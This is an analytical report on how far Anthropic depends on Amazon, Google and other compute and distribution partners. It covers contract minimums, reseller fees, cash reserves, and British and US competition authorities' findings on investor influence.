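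Musk's opinions add to the risk. Early in 2026 he called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil". After the deal, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, he wrote that he had spent time with the company's staff and that Claude would probably be good as long as they examined themselves critically. His social media post was not a contract term, but the head of a competing laboratory had said publicly that his view of Anthropic's conduct affected his willingness to supply it. With SpaceXAI, Anthropic relies less on Amazon and Google and more on a third rival, which has promised it far less.

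SpaceX has a strong commercial reason to keep Anthropic, its largest customer. In November Musk said Anthropic might want another 10 gigawatts, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026). That would equal everything Amazon, Google and Broadcom agreed to add in the spring. But Musk was promoting demand for something he sells, and a possible order does not provide Anthropic with any chips.

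### Broadcom, AMD and the chips underneath

Most of what Broadcom offers Anthropic depends on Google's technology, so Broadcom is a less independent supplier than it looks. Under the April agreement, Anthropic will have access to about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity through Broadcom from 2027, according to CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*. Broadcom told investors that Anthropic's use of the capacity depended on Anthropic's "continued commercial success". Verdict reported that on the same day Broadcom disclosed it would supply Google with networking and other parts for its AI hardware until 2031. If Anthropic and Google fell out, Broadcom would have to weigh one large customer against another, and it could not easily sell TPUs against the wishes of Google, which designs them.

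Broadcom has also offered Anthropic up to $42 billion of financing. In October, a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to fund a new company that will buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic. Dina reports that Broadcom will absorb losses on this $63 billion deal if Anthropic defaults. The chips are probably TPUs too, given Broadcom's other business with Anthropic. If so, Anthropic has found credit outside its two backers but is using it to get hardware designed by one of them, Google.

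The TPU capacity that Anthropic has ordered for 2028 to 2031 has the same problem. Renting from several data center owners protects Anthropic if one of them builds late or charges too much, but not if Google makes fewer TPUs or changes the next one in a way that suits Gemini but not Claude.

AMD offers an alternative to both backers' chips. James (2026), in *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*, reports that Anthropic already uses an earlier AMD chip, so it has some experience with AMD hardware. AMD also agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic in stages, as its chips reach delivery and use milestones, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AMD Says Will Invest up to $5 Bn in Anthropic* (2026). Smaller suppliers add a little more variety. Forkast describes a six-year, $10 billion deal with Volta Infra in Norway for 133 megawatts of capacity using Nvidia chips.

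### How Amazon and Google fared

A sole backer can stop a laboratory from buying from other suppliers. For more than five years, until January 2025, OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to use another company's cloud. Parts of Anthropic's cloud contracts are confidential, but the contracts did not prevent it from signing with Microsoft, SpaceXAI and AMD. Anthropic was therefore freer to choose its suppliers in 2026 than OpenAI had been during those years.

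The newcomers did not take business away from the backers overall. Google signed its present contract in March 2026 and Amazon in April, both after the Microsoft deal, and their combined minimums are about five times Microsoft's. Both also invested more. The arrival of a third cloud company may have spurred them to bid harder, as the mutual-check view predicts. But Anthropic's sales had more than tripled in a few months, and it needed far more compute from all its suppliers. Growth on that scale would explain the larger contracts even if Microsoft's arrival had no effect on either backer.

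The other suppliers' terms are a better test of Anthropic's bargaining power than their size. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed that Anthropic could cancel capacity Microsoft failed to deliver. Anthropic's filing describes no such right in the Google and Amazon contracts, although both were signed later and could have included one. Those contracts do allow certain adjustments and exceptions to the minimums, which might cover late delivery. Google and Amazon also offered up to $35 billion of further financing between them, more than Microsoft did. Anthropic may have preferred the money to an easier exit, or it may have had too little bargaining power to get both.

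Anthropic also extended Amazon a courtesy by repeating, when it announced the Microsoft deal, the April TPU order and the May funding round, that Amazon remained its primary cloud provider and training partner. Amazon may have asked for this statement, or Anthropic may have volunteered it to keep an important supplier happy. If it was a concession, it was a minor one, and Amazon was poorly placed to complain about other partners anyway because it had agreed that February to invest $50 billion in OpenAI.

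A private objection would not appear in any of these announcements, and the shortage does not show whether either backer favoured its own models. Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers could put their own needs first. If Google had kept chips for Gemini in the spring of 2026, Anthropic would have run short and imposed usage limits, but it would have done so even if every chip had arrived on time, because it had planned for much slower growth. To identify the cause, an outsider would need to know how much each backer had promised for those months and how much it delivered.

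Google has been short of compute itself. It pays SpaceX $920 million a month for capacity, and Musk says it wants more, according to *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026). This shortage gives Google a motive to ration capacity among its own customers, though renting from SpaceX is also a way to avoid that. Either way, Google probably had few spare machines to offer Anthropic if Anthropic fell out with Amazon. Anthropic is also a SpaceX customer, so if both companies want more SpaceX capacity, as Musk suggests, Google could drive up the price of an important alternative to Anthropic's two backers.

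### Counting suppliers

A simple count of Anthropic's suppliers would give a small cloud company in Norway the same weight as Google. To account for size, economists square each supplier's share of the total and add the squares. The sum is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration, and dividing 1 by it gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same concentration. For two suppliers with half the business each, the index is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the result is 2. If one had 90 percent and the other 10 percent, the result would be about 1.2.

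Anthropic's minimums are $121.3 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, or about 44, 40 and 16 percent of the $276.2 billion total. The squares of these shares add up to 0.378, and dividing 1 by that sum gives the equivalent of 2.65 equal suppliers. Without Microsoft, the figure would be just under 2. Adding the $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI raises it to about 3.6, with Google at 31 percent, SpaceXAI at 30, Amazon at 28 and Microsoft at 11.

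The higher figure combines the minimums Anthropic must pay the three clouds with the most it would pay SpaceXAI, $120.5 billion. It would pay SpaceXAI that much only if neither side gives notice before 2029. If either side ended both agreements at the first opportunity, Anthropic would pay SpaceXAI at most about $19 billion from December 2026 onward. Using $19 billion instead of $120.5 billion lowers the result to about 3.0.

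Anthropic looks less independent when the same contracts are grouped by chip. Microsoft and SpaceXAI both supply Nvidia chips, and for simplicity the calculation below treats all of Google's minimum as TPUs and all of Amazon's as Trainium. It uses $137.5 billion, the midpoint of Anthropic's estimate, for the TPU capacity the company has ordered for 2028 to 2031.

| What the calculation includes | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
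|---|---|
| Minimums with Google, Amazon and Microsoft | 2.65 |
| Minimums, plus SpaceXAI's ceiling | 3.6 |
| Minimums, plus SpaceXAI payments until the earliest exit | 3.0 |
| Minimums and SpaceXAI's ceiling, grouped by chip designer | 2.9 |
| The same grouping, plus TPUs for 2028 to 2031 | 2.7 |

The last row matters most for Anthropic's relationship with Google. Including the later TPUs raises the share of spending that depends on Google's chip designs to about 48 percent, although Google is only one of several companies supplying those TPUs.

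These sums leave out much of Anthropic's spending. The three cloud minimums are about 31 percent of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic had signed for by early November, and the prices and exit terms of many other deals are less clear. The method also leaves out spare capacity. Four suppliers of equal size would score 4 even if all were full and none could take over another's work.

### What the cash can buy

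Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its November share offering and the private sale alongside it, according to Zinner. Suppliers provided more than a fifth of the money raised. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, the memory maker Micron and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC together bought about $26.0 billion of non-voting stock, Anthropic announced. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of this stock as "primarily strategic business partners".

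Google's $10 billion and AMD's $2.5 billion counted towards financing already promised, so the sale brought in about $105 billion beyond existing commitments. Anthropic already held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. With all the proceeds of the sale, it now has about $249 billion, minus whatever it has spent since.

The $25 billion that Google and Amazon may still provide is only a tenth of Anthropic's cash. The backers' power to withhold money has probably weakened more than any other kind of leverage they have.

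The cash also makes the minimum commitments less of a threat in a dispute. If Anthropic stopped using Amazon's chips for a year and still owed the average minimum, it would waste $11 billion, or about 4 percent of its cash. Paying for both the unused chips and their replacements would be a bad bargain, but Anthropic could survive it, and a supplier that knows this has less reason to think Anthropic can't leave.

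But Anthropic has signed commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and its cash would cover a little over a quarter of them. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic has more than three times that amount in cash, so it can meet those bills for now. If its sales stopped growing, however, the payments would gradually use up the cash that now makes it less dependent on its backers, and it might need their financing again.

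Anthropic also can't get chips quickly, even with cash. It ordered from AMD in July 2026 and will get the first gigawatt in the first half of 2027. The Broadcom capacity it ordered in April also begins to arrive in 2027, at least nine months after the order. Colossus 1 was an exception because a rival happened to have a finished data centre it no longer needed. If Amazon or Google refused to supply a future generation of chips, Anthropic could outbid other customers for what was available elsewhere, but it would probably face a shortage for most of a year.

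Anthropic is spending some of its money to reduce its dependence on cloud providers. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, partners will find land and power and run data centres dedicated to Anthropic, which will lease the compute. Forlini reports rent of $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest, and says Anthropic expects the programme to make up a growing share of its compute. The programme would replace some of the expensive short-term capacity, and Anthropic would not be renting the new capacity from Amazon or Google. It might still depend on Google's chip designs, because it could fill the data centres with TPUs.

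## Selling Claude through the backers' clouds

Anthropic relies on Amazon and Google for customers as well as chips. A company that already rents servers from Amazon can get Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI models. Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry also offer Claude to their customers, and developers can buy directly from Anthropic, according to the research firm Sacra. Bedrock customers connect their software to a Claude model and pay for usage through their Amazon bill. Amazon takes a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic.

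Anthropic still sets Claude's price, delivers the service and has its own contract with the customer, according to 智通财经's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026), a Chinese account of the draft prospectus that Reuters obtained. So as a reseller, Google probably could not block the price cut imagined earlier. But the clouds may have leverage in other ways, because they charge fees, promote their own models, see Anthropic's prices and collect its customers' payments.

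### How much the clouds sell

| Period | Share of Anthropic's revenue | Sales through clouds | Clouds included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 percent | About $5 million | Amazon and Google |
| 2024 | 32 percent | About $124 million | Amazon and Google |
| 2025 | 47 percent | $2.16 billion | Amazon and Google |
| First half of 2026 | 48 percent | About $7.8 billion | Amazon, Google and Microsoft |
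| First nine months of 2026 | 44 percent | About $14.6 billion | Amazon, Google and Microsoft |

The figures don't all include the same clouds, but this matters little for the earlier years because Microsoft signed with Anthropic only in November 2025. 星島日報's *Anthropic依賴三大巨頭* (2026) attributes the 48 percent to all three companies. Lichtenberg does the same for the 44 percent, which comes from the final prospectus. McEachran (2026), in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, gives 48 percent for January to September, but that is almost certainly a mistake, because EconoTimes dates the figure to the first half of the year and the October filing's accounts ended in June.

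The two figures for 2026 imply that the clouds' share fell to about 40 percent in the third quarter. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $17.0 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). About $6.8 billion came through the clouds and $10.1 billion came directly, more than Anthropic had sold directly in the previous six months.

Amazon and Google would both prefer customers to buy Claude through their clouds, so this is a small test of whether their shared interest holds Anthropic back. That interest evidently did not stop direct sales from growing faster than cloud sales. But Amazon and Google had little reason to object, since their own sales of Claude almost certainly rose too, and Anthropic may not have steered customers away from the clouds. It had relaxed the usage limits on its subscriptions in May, which gave it more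 to sell directly.

### What the clouds charge

Anthropic paid about $351 million in distribution fees on its $2.16 billion of cloud sales in 2025. That is 16 cents per dollar of sales, a calculation that 龙 credits to Reuters.

The rate seems to have been lower before that and much higher since. Anthropic reported in its October filing that fees to channel partners rose by $341 million in 2025 (quoted in Haranas, 2026, *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO*). If the fees reached $351 million that year, they were only about $10 million in 2024, or 8 cents per dollar of 2024 cloud sales.

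In the first half of 2026 the fees were $2.7 billion higher than a year earlier. Haranas's headline gives this increase as the total, which is close, because Anthropic spent only $120 million on sales, marketing and partnerships of every kind in the first half of 2025. The 2026 total must therefore be between $2.7 billion and about $2.8 billion, or roughly 35 cents per dollar of the $7.8 billion in cloud sales. "Channel partners" may include consultants as well as clouds, but even if consultants received $300 million, the clouds' share would be about 31 cents.

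A rate that doubles twice looks like a reseller using its power, but changes in the cost of running Claude could also explain it. Anthropic told investors that its sales and partnership costs, as a percentage of revenue, could vary with the terms of its distribution agreements and with "the cost to deliver our intelligence service". That cost would affect a fee set as a share of profit, but not a flat commission.

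Suppose a cloud takes half of what remains of each sale after the cost of running the model. If running Claude costs 68 cents of each dollar of sales, 32 cents remain and the cloud gets 16. If the cost falls to 30 cents, the cloud gets 35 under the same terms. Rijo reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs fell from 251 percent of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Those figures include the cost of developing models, so they don't give the profit on a sale, but they suggest that the cost of running Claude also fell as a share of sales.

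The fee figures therefore show that selling through the clouds has become expensive, but not that any cloud forced the price up. They are some evidence against the hope that rivalry between resellers would keep fees low, since the average fee rose even though Microsoft's arrival gave Anthropic a third cloud to sell through.

The clouds' fees also affect how dependent on them Anthropic appears. Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and records the cloud's cut as a marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. OpenAI has told its investors and staff that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replies that accounting rules call for this treatment because it is the principal in the sale. Subtracting the fees lowers the clouds' share of first-half revenue from 48 percent to about 37 percent.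 The lower figure is a better guide to what Anthropic would lose if those sales disappeared.

### Promoting their own models

Amazon can decide which models a Bedrock customer sees first and which ones its salespeople recommend. It has a reason to favour its own Nova models, because it doesn't have to share the proceeds from those with Anthropic.

The fee Amazon earns on Claude sales reduces this temptation. Suppose a dollar of sales costs 30 cents to deliver, whichever model the customer picks. Amazon would keep 70 cents from Nova and, if Anthropic bore the running costs, a 35-cent fee from Claude. If Amazon made Claude hard to find, it would gain 35 cents for every dollar that moved to Nova and lose 35 cents for every dollar that left for another cloud. It would come out ahead only if more than half of the lost Claude sales went to Nova. With a 16-cent fee, less than a quarter would be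 enough. The higher fee costs Anthropic money but gives Amazon more reason to sell Claude. Amazon's shares in Anthropic give it another reason.

Claude's sales through the clouds grew from $2.16 billion in all of 2025 to about $14.6 billion in nine months of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a broad effort to hide it. A milder bias could still exist. If Google's salespeople recommended Gemini to every undecided customer, Claude's sales might have grown sevenfold instead of eightfold, and the totals would look much the same. Google's staff might also recommend Gemini because they thought it was better for the job.

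### Seeing Anthropic's prices

A cloud provider that bills customers on Anthropic's behalf has to know what each one pays and how much it uses. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that the clouds have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms across the platforms they operate", as Lichtenberg reports. According to 智通财经, Anthropic also warned in the draft that this knowledge could affect how the clouds allocate compute and how hard they promote Anthropic's products.

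This information is valuable to a competitor. If Google could see that a bank had doubled its spending on Claude and was paying full list price, it would know to offer that bank a discount on Gemini, and roughly how large the discount had to be. Anthropic would not see the same information about Gemini's customers.

Anthropic says that Google can see its bills and could misuse them. Misuse would be hard to detect, because a Gemini discount based on those bills would look the same as one based on a good guess. Rules separating Google's billing staff from its Gemini sales team would reduce the risk, but only Google could confirm that its staff follow them.

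When Anthropic sells through several clouds, each provider sees only the sales on its own platform, so Amazon doesn't learn what Google's customers pay. A sole reseller would see every marketplace sale. But using several clouds also lets more rivals see some of Anthropic's sales, so a customer comparing offers from Amazon and Google might face two competitors that both know Anthropic's usual discount.

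### Collecting the bills

At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million. Third parties, mainly Amazon and Google, were responsible for collecting 60 percent of that, about $545 million, compared with 42 percent a year earlier. Anthropic warned that a dispute or delay could hurt its cash flow, even though its contracts are with the customers.

The clouds' share of unpaid bills was larger than their 47 percent share of sales, but this doesn't necessarily mean they were slow to pay. Many subscribers pay Anthropic in advance and so have no unpaid bills, and a fast-growing business has much of its year's sales still unpaid in December.

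A delay in the clouds' payments would have been more dangerous when Anthropic had less money. If all three clouds held back everything they collected in a quarter like the third of 2026, Anthropic would be waiting for about $4.4 billion after fees, less than 2 percent of the cash it had after the share offering. Anthropic also owes the clouds rent, so in a dispute over money each side would hold some that it owed the other, though withholding it would risk a breach of contract.

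If the commercial agreements that Zinner mentions include Bedrock, Amazon's right of set-off on its convertible notes could also let it keep money that Claude's customers had paid. It has little reason to do so while the notes are worth far more as shares.

### How easily customers could move

Supporters of the mutual-check view have a good reply to most of these worries. Customers can buy the same model from another cloud or from Anthropic, so a reseller that put Claude at a disadvantage would lose sales to the extent that customers are willing to switch. OpenAI's customers could also buy directly, but they could not switch to another cloud while Azure was the only one selling OpenAI's models.

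Moving Claude from one cloud to another is easier than replacing Claude with Gemini. The model is the same, so a customer doesn't have to rewrite its prompts or check whether the answers have become worse. Its engineers still have to change how their software connects and logs in, which could take a small software company a few days.

A bank might need much longer, because its records may already be on Amazon's servers and its security staff may have approved Amazon but not Google. It may also have promised Amazon a minimum amount of spending, as Anthropic has. Anthropic's commitment was 19 percent of AWS's total at the end of September, which implies that other customers had committed roughly $470 billion. If buying Claude on Bedrock counts towards those commitments, a customer that moved to Google might pay Google for Claude without reducing what it owes Amazon.

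Large customers have the most to gain from moving, because a small difference in price or service is worth a lot to them. About 250 customers each brought Anthropic more than $10 million in the year to September 2026, according to Rijo. Losing one large customer to a cloud would hurt Anthropic less than it would have in 2025, when two customers each supplied 12 percent of its revenue. In the first nine months of 2026, the five largest together supplied about 25 percent, and none supplied more than 10 percent, McEachran reports.

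The earlier example gives a rough idea of how many customers would have to follow Claude if Amazon dropped it. Anthropic keeps 35 cents of each dollar of sales through Amazon, after the fee and the cost of running the model. It keeps 70 cents of each dollar of direct sales, before the cost of finding and billing customers. If half of the spending moved to Anthropic directly and the rest disappeared, Anthropic would earn about as much as before. If customers went to Google's cloud instead, Anthropic would need nearly all of them to move to maintain its earnings, and it would need enough chips there to serve them.

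Amazon would lose too, but less relative to its size. At 35 cents per dollar of sales, the three clouds earned about $2.4 billion in fees in the third quarter, an annual rate of $9.5 billion. The sales behind those fees were 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue. The fees are useful to a cloud division, and a customer who left to get Claude might move other work too.

The mutual-check view is weaker when customers won't switch clouds, which a count of resellers doesn't show. If Amazon's customers will buy only through Amazon and Google's only through Google, Anthropic needs both clouds to reach everyone. Neither cloud can then replace the other, so each can charge Anthropic for access to its own customers. This would help explain why fees rose even as Anthropic added a reseller.

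The third-quarter fall in the clouds' share does not show how many customers are like this. The share may have fallen because existing customers moved from Bedrock to Anthropic, or because new ones bought directly from the start. Only the first would show that a customer can leave a cloud and keep Claude.

Anthropic is also paying for a sales network that doesn't belong to its backers. In March 2026 it committed an initial $100 million to train and support consulting firms that install Claude for businesses. By the end of September, more than 150,000 people at over 4,000 organisations had earned Anthropic's certificates, according to Haranas. These consultants can reach companies without Amazon's salespeople, and they could do the technical work of moving a customer to another cloud. Many of their clients will still want Claude on the cloud they already use, and Anthropic will owe a fee on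 those sales.

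## What competition authorities found about both arrangements

Competition authorities in Britain and the United States have read unpublished contracts and internal documents about Anthropic's backers, so their findings are some of the best evidence on how the partnerships worked in 2023 and 2024. But the authorities examined whether one company controlled another or whether competition suffered, which are narrower questions than whether Anthropic is independent. For example, Google could make a decision very expensive for Anthropic without controlling the company or harming any customer.

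### Influence and control in British law

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined all three partnerships under merger law, which covers more than outright purchases. The law recognises three levels of control. The lowest is material influence, the ability to significantly affect a company's commercial policy. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine that policy without legal control. The highest is a controlling interest, which is legal control.

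A backer that could veto some of a laboratory's plans might have material influence, while one that could choose the plans would have de facto control. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), there is no "bright line" between the two, and each ranges from weak to strong.

To review a deal, the CMA must also show that the deal meets a size test. In 2024, either the target needed UK turnover above £70 million, or the two companies together had to supply at least 25 percent of some product in Britain. For a completed deal, the CMA has four months to act after the deal closes or the important facts come out, whichever is later. The CMA considers whether a deal harms competition only after establishing that it can review the deal, and it did not reach that question in any of the three cases.

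When the CMA assesses material influence, it considers an investor's leverage as well as its votes. It can look at supply contracts, and at loans that the investor could threaten to withdraw. According to a footnote in the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), it can also ask whether a company no longer wants to pursue strategies that it expects would cause conflict with the investor.

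| | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic | Microsoft and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 September 2024 | 19 November 2024 | 5 March 2025 |
| Finding on influence | None reached | No material influence | High material influence, but no de facto control |
| Reason for closing the case | Anthropic too small in Britain | Google lacked the lowest level of control | Microsoft's control had not risen to a higher level |
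| Role of other backers in the reasoning | None | Amazon's presence counted against Google's influence | New suppliers and investors counted against Microsoft's control |

### Amazon's influence, left undecided

By the time of the CMA's decision, Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) lists several rights that came with the investment. Amazon could consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, raise concerns with the company, and use Anthropic's models in its own services under a non-exclusive licence.

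The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* mentions another right, which the full text redacts. If control of Anthropic was about to change, Amazon would hear first and have time to make a counteroffer. Like Microsoft's right of first refusal at OpenAI, this right could have discouraged other bidders. It matters less now that the founders and the trust control Anthropic's votes, and it may have ended with the share offering.

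The CMA thought that rights like these could contribute to material influence, as could a supply contract that made Anthropic dependent on Amazon. It did not decide whether they did, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and the CMA found no product for which the two companies reached the 25 percent share.

The CMA closed the Amazon case because Anthropic was small in Britain, so the decision is no evidence about Amazon's influence either way. Headlines such as ABC News' *Amazon's $4 billion partnership with AI startup Anthropic gets UK competition clearance* make the decision sound like approval. Amazon's response was more precise, welcoming the CMA's acknowledgment that it lacked jurisdiction. The CMA mentioned Google only as another investor in Anthropic and another place to buy Claude.

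### Google's influence and the presence of Amazon

Anthropic did not meet the turnover test in the Google case either, but this time the CMA also reached a view on influence. It concluded that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic, after examining Google's roles as a shareholder, supplier of compute, seller of Claude and source of funds, and reading many internal documents.

Amazon's involvement affected the CMA's reasoning at three points. Google had a right to consult with Anthropic's managers, but other investors had the same or similar rights, and the CMA noted that their interests might not align with Google's. The published text redacts their names, but Amazon was almost certainly one of them, since the earlier decision lists such a right for Amazon. Google's expertise might have given its advice special weight, but Amazon had considerable expertise too. Anthropic also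 got compute from both companies, and the CMA thought Anthropic appeared to have arranged its supplies to avoid depending on one provider.

This is the closest any authority has come to endorsing the view that the two backers limit each other's influence. The law firm Weil also reads the decision as resting largely on Google's supply and distribution agreements not being exclusive. The CMA was more cautious, writing that a non-exclusive supplier can still have material influence. It relied on the documents as well as on the number of suppliers.

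The documents showed extensive contact between Google and Anthropic, mostly about technical matters. The CMA found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests when setting its commercial policy, or that Google sought to influence that policy. Anthropic told the CMA that it did not base its strategy on how its investors' other businesses would fare.

That finding is better evidence on self-censorship than anything in the prospectus, because it comes from outsiders who read the companies' internal documents. It makes frequent, open deference to Google in those years unlikely. But those documents would not have included ideas that managers dropped before anyone wrote them down. The CMA also did not need to examine how Anthropic would fare if Amazon and Google wanted the same thing, such as limits on Anthropic's direct sales.

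The finding is also limited because it concerns Google, which was Anthropic's secondary cloud provider in 2023, while Amazon was the primary one. If one backer's presence weakens the other's influence, the effect should be easiest to see in the smaller supplier. The CMA closed the Amazon case without deciding the harder question of whether Google's presence was enough to restrain Amazon.

The decision also shows that a regulator can be unaware of a backer's rights for eighteen months. Google and Anthropic signed the first version of the side letter containing the consultation right in October 2022, and the CMA learned of these rights in April 2024, while it was investigating Amazon.

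After the decision, Anthropic repeated that it was an independent company, according to the East Anglian Daily Times. OpenAI's statements in its own case are a reason to give such assurances little weight.

### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft could not materially influence it, but Microsoft later acknowledged that it had been able to do so since 2019. In September 2024, while the two companies were negotiating over OpenAI's restructuring, OpenAI changed its account to describe Microsoft's hold over five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used that hold. Both of OpenAI's accounts suited its interests at the time, so the CMA's own reading of the documents is more useful than either.

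The CMA agreed that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, but it was years too late to review the original investment. It could act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control. It began looking into the partnership in December 2023, after Microsoft had helped Sam Altman return as OpenAI's chief executive. It concluded that Microsoft had influenced those events but had not driven them. OpenAI's executives and staff had also put pressure on the board.

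The rest of the evidence covered money, compute and intellectual property. Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence over OpenAI's policy. Its control of compute let it put significant pressure on OpenAI and may have weakened OpenAI's incentive to act independently. The published text redacts most of the examples, but parts of some are still readable. In early 2023, OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. When Apple wanted to build ChatGPT into its devices, Microsoft was apparently content to let OpenAI make the deal.

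The CMA decided that Microsoft could strongly influence OpenAI's policy but could not determine it. OpenAI had sought compute elsewhere, found new investors and made deals that did not suit Microsoft. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, and obtained a $4.4 billion credit line from banks. In January 2025 OpenAI gained some freedom to buy compute from others. The CMA gave particular weight to this change, though it noted that important limits remained.

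The decision therefore supports the idea that extra suppliers and investors reduce a backer's power. But even after these changes, the CMA thought Microsoft could use compute to exert a high degree of influence.

The decisions suggest that Google had less influence over Anthropic in 2024 than Microsoft had over OpenAI. This fits the view that rival backers check each other's influence, but the number of backers was not the only difference. Microsoft had invested over $13 billion and held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, while Google had invested about $2.55 billion and was not Anthropic's main supplier. A finding on Amazon's influence would have allowed a fairer comparison.

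According to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*, the CMA announced its decision on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI one day after formally launching its inquiry, and some critics thought government pressure to promote economic growth had guided it. Rosa Curling of Foxglove, a campaign group, said that large technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator. The one-day inquiry is weak evidence of government pressure, because the CMA had already been investigating for fifteen months. The formal inquiry in the Google case was also short, lasting less than four weeks, as the CMA's *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024) records. The CMA stated that its decision on Microsoft was not a finding that the partnership raised no competition concerns.

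### The FTC's study of the contracts

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to hand over information about the same three partnerships. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies had to provide their agreements, explain their reasons for the deals and describe their influence over each other. They also had to produce senior managers' documents about exclusivity, privileged access and limits on a partner's decisions.

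*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), an FTC staff report published that January, draws on material the companies supplied until September 2024. To protect trade secrets, staff removed many names and often wrote only that "at least one" partnership had a certain feature, which could mean Microsoft's alone. Where they referred to multiple partnerships, at least one must have been Anthropic's, because two of the three partnerships were.

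| Right or commitment | Partnerships that had it | What follows for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Spending commitments | All three | It had promised money to both backers |
| Access to some core model technology | More than one | At least one of its backers had this |
| Limits on sharing benefits with other clouds | More than one | At least one of its contracts had these |
| Consultation with the laboratory's managers | At least one | Both backers had this, according to the CMA |
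| Advance notice of important decisions | At least one | Unclear |
| New models on the backer's cloud as soon as on the laboratory's own service | At least one | Unclear |

The second row qualifies the earlier comparison with OpenAI. As far as outsiders can tell, Amazon and Google never had anything as broad as Microsoft's exclusive licence. But at least one of them had access to some of Anthropic's models, training methods or source code, which is more than a reseller needs.

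The limits on sharing benefits matter more for the dispute between the two views. A laboratory with two backers can reward the more helpful one, perhaps by giving it a new model a month early. A contract that guarantees one backer equal treatment prevents this. FTC staff found an internal document in which a cloud company listed what it wanted to match, including release dates, features, prices, marketing and the pay of its partner's salespeople.

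At least one partnership also restricted direct sales. The laboratory could not release a model on its own service before releasing it on the backer's cloud, and it could not offer direct customers substantially better models. If Anthropic had accepted this term, it would have had a harder time drawing customers away from the cloud marketplaces, even without a threat from either backer. Any such term did not prevent Anthropic's direct sales from growing quickly in the third quarter of 2026.

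### Circular spending and shared information

FTC staff called the spending commitments "circular" because much of the money a cloud company invested came back to it as payment for cloud services. According to public reports, Anthropic's early commitments were to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon over five years and at least $3 billion with Google. Google had invested about $2.55 billion at that point, so Anthropic had promised to spend more with Google than Google had invested.

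One cloud company wrote that building for its partner carried little risk. If the laboratory ran out of money, the company expected to recover its spending, and it could rent the machines to others or use them itself. The company was writing about bankruptcy, but having other customers would also make it easier for it to walk away from a dispute.

The backers also learned a lot from their partners. At least one received weekly revenue trends and customer updates, and at least one had a contract that required its partner to share financial and performance data. In at least one partnership, employees could work inside the other company, and one company described them as the main way technical knowledge was passed on. At least one backer planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. One document compared a partnership to a "crystal ball" that showed future AI infrastructure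 needs.

Some documents are consistent with the view that the two backers limit each other's influence. At least one cloud company wanted its partnership partly to keep a major laboratory from training its models entirely on a competitor's chips. A backer with that motive has something to lose if the laboratory moves its work.

Other evidence fits the double-dependence view. One cloud company described its partnership as a bridge until its own models were competitive. Google already had leading models, so the company was probably Amazon or Microsoft. A backer that thinks this way needs the laboratory less each year, so in Emerson's terms the laboratory loses power over it even if their contract stays the same.

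Staff also gave an example of switching costs. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and a note in its public code suggests that it was still moving in December 2020, seventeen months later. Anthropic might not face the same delay because it has since built software to run Claude on several kinds of chip, but it also trains and serves far larger models than OpenAI did then.

Staff warned in the study that contracts could make it harder to change clouds or use several, and that a laboratory with few clouds to choose from might accept longer commitments than it wanted. They said they had not assessed whether anyone had broken the law, and that measuring the effect on competition was beyond their scope. The study also did not test whether having two backers made Anthropic freer than OpenAI.

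### The commissioners' disagreement

Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, supported publishing the study but objected to its fifth section, on the partnerships' possible effects. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions. He advised readers to skip the section or read it with "tremendous skepticism".

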